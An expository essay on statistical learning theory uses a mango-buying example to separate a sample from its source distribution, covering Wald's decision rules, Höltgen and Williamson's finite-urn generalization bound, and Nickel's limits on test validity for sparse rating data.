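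The effect of moving the cheese depends on when it is moved. In the main example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right and slips to the opposite side a quarter of the time. With cheese on the right in 90% of trials, going right finds it with probability 0.70 and going left with probability 0.30. If the cheese is instead on the left in 90% of all trials, a mouse that learns from experience will go left. If someone moves the cheese to the left for one trial after the mouse has formed its habit of going right, the mouse will still go right.

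Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to machine learning. A model trained by reinforcement learning usually does not adapt once its parameters are frozen, but training in a changed environment would have produced a different model. They therefore consider the training process an agent, but generally not the frozen model.

For the mango buyer, the corresponding change is in the share of good mangoes, which determines each prediction's average loss. This change can happen before or after the buyer collects the sample.

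First, if the share of good mangoes at the market changes from 70% to 20% while the ten mangoes in the notebook stay the same, the program still goes through the same entries, makes the same updates and arrives at the same prediction of 0.4, even though the population risk of that prediction falls from 0.30 to 0.20. But if one bad mango in the notebook is changed to a good one, the prediction rises to 0.5.

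Now change the market first and let the buyer collect a new sample. The following table gives averages over all samples of ten.

| Market that supplied the sample | Average prediction | Risk at the first market | Risk at the second market |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 70% good | 0.7 | 0.231 | 0.431 |
| Second, 20% good | 0.2 | 0.476 | 0.176 |

The average prediction changes with the source, in the direction that lowers the risk on that source. The direction matters because a buyer who always predicted the share of bad mangoes would also respond to the source, but in a way that usually raised the risk.

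A single run on a fixed sample therefore responds only to S, while the procedure that draws a sample and trains on it responds to P, because P influences which sample it draws. Much of the disagreement about GPT-3 comes from using "training" for both the run and the procedure.

It is unrealistic to suppose that a very large sample could stay the same if its source changed. A sample of ten mangoes has exactly four good ones 3.7% of the time in the first market and 8.8% of the time in the second, so a notebook with that result could easily come from either. A notebook of a million mangoes with 70% good ones would practically never come from the second market. So in a long training run on fresh data, the difference between responding to the sample and responding to the source remains in principle but has little practical effect.

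Changing the second market has no effect in either case, so neither the run nor the procedure responds to Q. That changes if data from Q enter the pipeline. Suppose the buyer starts from 0.5, trains on the original notebook, and stops when the loss on a large held-out set from the second market is lowest. With 20% good mangoes there, every step towards 0.4 lowers that loss, and the buyer ends at 0.4. If 70% were good, every step would raise it, and the buyer would stay at 0.5. The pipeline now responds to Q, even though the gradients still come only from the notebook.

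The same test shows which loss the procedure tracks. Suppose errors on bad mangoes cost the buyer three times as much as errors on good ones. The best prediction for the first market is then about 0.44. If the program still uses the ordinary squared loss, its average prediction remains 0.7. The procedure's predictions depend on the source and the loss in the code, so the buyer's real costs have no influence until somebody changes that code.

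### An estimate and the quantity it estimates

Statisticians have terms for this distinction. The 0.4 in the notebook is an *estimate*, the 0.7 at the market is the quantity estimated, or *estimand*, and the rule "predict the share in the sample" is an *estimator*. A pollster who finds that 400 of 1,000 respondents support a candidate has calculated the level of support among those 1,000 people, and the calculation would be the same whatever the rest of the electorate thought. The 40% is an estimate for the electorate because of how the pollster chose the respondents, and it would be a poor estimate for another country.

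A poll can be about a whole population even though the pollster never calculates the true share. In the same way, a program can work with R_S while the procedure is judged by how well it lowers R_P. But whether R_S is a good estimate of R_Q depends on how the sample relates to the second market, not on what the buyer wants.

Dominitz and Manski's recommendation to evaluate over all possible samples goes back to Abraham Wald's work from 1939 onwards. Wald's *statistical decision function* assigns a choice to every possible sample. A low loss on the observed sample does not count in its favor, so overfitting is not a separate concern.

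Such an evaluation does not require knowing P. When a share p of the mangoes are good, predicting the sample share from ten mangoes has an average excess risk of p(1 − p)/10, which is highest, at 0.025, when p is one half. Another rule adds √10/2, or about 1.58, imaginary good mangoes and the same number of imaginary bad ones to the notebook before taking the share. Its average excess risk is 0.0144 for every p, and no rule has a lower maximum. For the notebook with four good mangoes, it predicts 0.424.

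A buyer could choose this rule in advance by the criterion that Dominitz and Manski favour, which picks the rule whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. The plain share does better when nearly all the mangoes are good or nearly all are bad. The choice depends on how population risk behaves under every possible P, so R_P can guide the design of a procedure without anyone computing it for the actual market.

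Practitioners often generalize from the population that supplies the data to the population of interest without saying so. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued for judging models by their accuracy on test data, assuming only that the data are independent draws from some unknown distribution. Dominitz and Manski suspect that he meant the distribution on which people would use the model, and note that researchers have since often applied the method without that assumption.

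### If there is no source distribution

All of this assumes that P exists. Höltgen and Williamson (2026), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, argue that no such distribution exists when data describe people. *On Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026), which Benjamin Recht co-wrote, also questions the usual assumption that training data and new data are independent draws from an infinite population.

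Höltgen and Williamson give the example of a lender whose records include only three people with a certain combination of very high income and other favourable attributes. Two of them defaulted. It would be odd to say that the true probability of default for such people is 2/3, since one more case would change it to 1/2 or 3/4. The figure also depends on whether the population covers 10 years or 20, and no fact determines which is correct. The lender would not want to learn this figure anyway, because a useful model captures the general pattern that people with higher incomes default less often.

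Researchers used US census data on income to test how much the choice of population matters. For the four largest states, they trained some models on data from 2017 and others on data from 2014 to 2017, then compared their predictions for 2018. Accuracy was about the same, but roughly 10% of the predictions differed by at least 10%. This disagreement alone does not refute the existence of a source distribution, because models trained on different samples from a single distribution would also disagree. Models trained on 2014 data became less accurate with each later year, which is stronger evidence against a single stable distribution.

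Höltgen and Williamson argue that describing that decline as a shift from one distribution to another only adds a second abstract object. If each conditional probability depends on two or three people, the shift can be almost anything.

Their alternative is a finite population. Imagine an urn that contains every example of interest, from which someone takes n for training and leaves at least as many behind. For two labels and a class of models with VC dimension h, they adapt Vapnik's proof to count the possible draws. The share of draws in which some model's error on the remaining examples differs from its training error by more than ε is less than

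$$9\,\frac{(2n)^h}{h!}\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/4},$$

provided that n is above 2/ε. For the rule that calls a mango good if it is soft enough, h is 1. With 10,000 training examples, the difference is at most 0.078 for every cutoff in at least 95% of draws. The original bound of Vapnik and Chervonenkis gave 0.11, because its constants are looser. Höltgen and Williamson's version contains no probabilities, only a count of the ways to draw the sample.

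The buyer's problem changes very little. Suppose the first market has 1,010 mangoes, of which 707 are good. The buyer tries ten and finds four good ones, so 703 of the remaining 1,000 are good. A prediction of 0.4 has an average loss of 0.301 on those 1,000, compared with the old population risk of 0.30. The old risk was an expectation that nobody could observe, but this is an ordinary average that someone could calculate after trying all the mangoes.

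The gradient argument also holds for a finite supply of mangoes, provided that the buyer takes them in random order and uses each once. The next mango is then equally likely to be any of those left. At a prediction of 0.4, its average slope is 2(0.4 − 0.703) = −0.606, which equals the slope of the average loss on the remaining mangoes. Each step of a single pass therefore follows, on average, the slope of the loss on mangoes that the buyer has not yet used.

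The two changes to the market also have different effects. Replacing the 1,000 remaining mangoes does not change a run on the original ten, but replacing the contents of the urn before the buyer draws from it shifts the results toward the new contents.

The finite version gives no reason to think that the actual draw is typical. The theorem shows that most ways of dividing the urn are harmless. To conclude that a particular division is probably harmless, one must assume something like equal probability for all of them, which Höltgen and Williamson describe as an additional assumption. This assumption is often false. For example, a lender trains on past applicants and uses the model on future ones, and no random draw decided which were which. Theories with a source distribution have the same weakness, but the urn makes it easier to see because the user has to specify which examples are in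 it and how the training examples were drawn.

Höltgen and Williamson accept source distributions in some cases, as useful idealizations for stable systems such as gambling devices and pseudo-random number generators. They add that many languages may be stable enough for the assumption to be harmless in language modelling. For GPT-3, one of the distributions was real in an ordinary sense, because OpenAI set the proportions in which the program sampled its collected text. No such mechanism produced the web pages themselves, so a claim about "typical internet text" depends much more on what someone decides to count.

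### Test scores for a system nobody samples evenly

Even if everyone agrees on the population of interest, the available data may not be enough to show how well a model does on it. *No free delivery service* (Nickel, 2024) studies passively collected data from social systems, such as users' ratings of films they happened to watch. The target is the average error over all pairs of users and films, including the many that the system would hardly ever produce.

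Nickel considers every *possible world*, meaning every complete table of ratings that fits the observed data and the assumptions. A setting is *test-valid* if, for at least one model, the estimated risk is close to the true risk in nearly all of those worlds. A single model is enough to meet this requirement, so failing it is serious.

The main assumption is that the table has a limited *rank* k, which means that k traits of each user and each film determine the ratings. Suppose there are two traits, action and romance. One user has rated only one film, which has one unit of each trait, and gave it a 4. The user's taste could be 4 for action and 0 for romance, or the reverse. For a film with one unit of action and no romance, these tastes would give ratings of 4 and 0. The user's only rating fits both tastes, so it cannot show which is right, whether the developer puts it in the training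 set or the test set.

For rank k, users and films generally need at least k ratings each, and those ratings must connect them to others that also have enough. Nickel proves that where this fails, no estimate of the risk over all pairs is valid, even with importance weights. In social systems a few users and items account for most of the data, so most users soon have too few ratings as k increases. With figures that match Book Crossing, a dataset of book ratings, all users have enough ratings for rank 8, 58.8% for rank 10, 11.3% for rank 20 and 0.2% for rank 100.

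Nickel also fitted 100 different tables of rank 50 to MovieLens 100k, a standard set of film ratings. All of them reproduced the observed ratings almost perfectly. But on half of the unobserved ratings, two of these tables differed by 23% to 49% of the range of values, depending on which two were compared. The problem affected some groups more than others. At rank 60, test results would be valid for 67% of the technicians in the data but only 14% of the homemakers.

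These results depend on assumptions that a developer could dispute. Nickel treats all tables that fit as equally probable, much as Wolpert did with all possible histories, although the limit on rank makes this assumption less extreme. A developer with good reason to expect some tastes more than others can rule out many of the tables. The theorem in its simplest form also lets ratings take any value, so errors can be arbitrarily large, but Nickel extends it to bounded ratings.

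The choice of target distribution matters even more. Held-out ratings can still give a valid estimate of risk for the kinds of user-film pairs that the system usually records. But claiming that the model works for every user and every film requires evidence about pairs that are almost absent from the data.

Nickel argues that the same applies to language models that answer questions. Web text covers popular subjects far more thoroughly than obscure ones. If GPT-3's objective were low loss over all the questions people might ask, one could not tell from held-out web text how close the model had come to it.

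Collecting more data in the same way helps very slowly, because most new ratings involve users and films that already have many. Nickel instead suggests using the pattern of existing ratings to find the users and films with too few, and collecting ratings for those.
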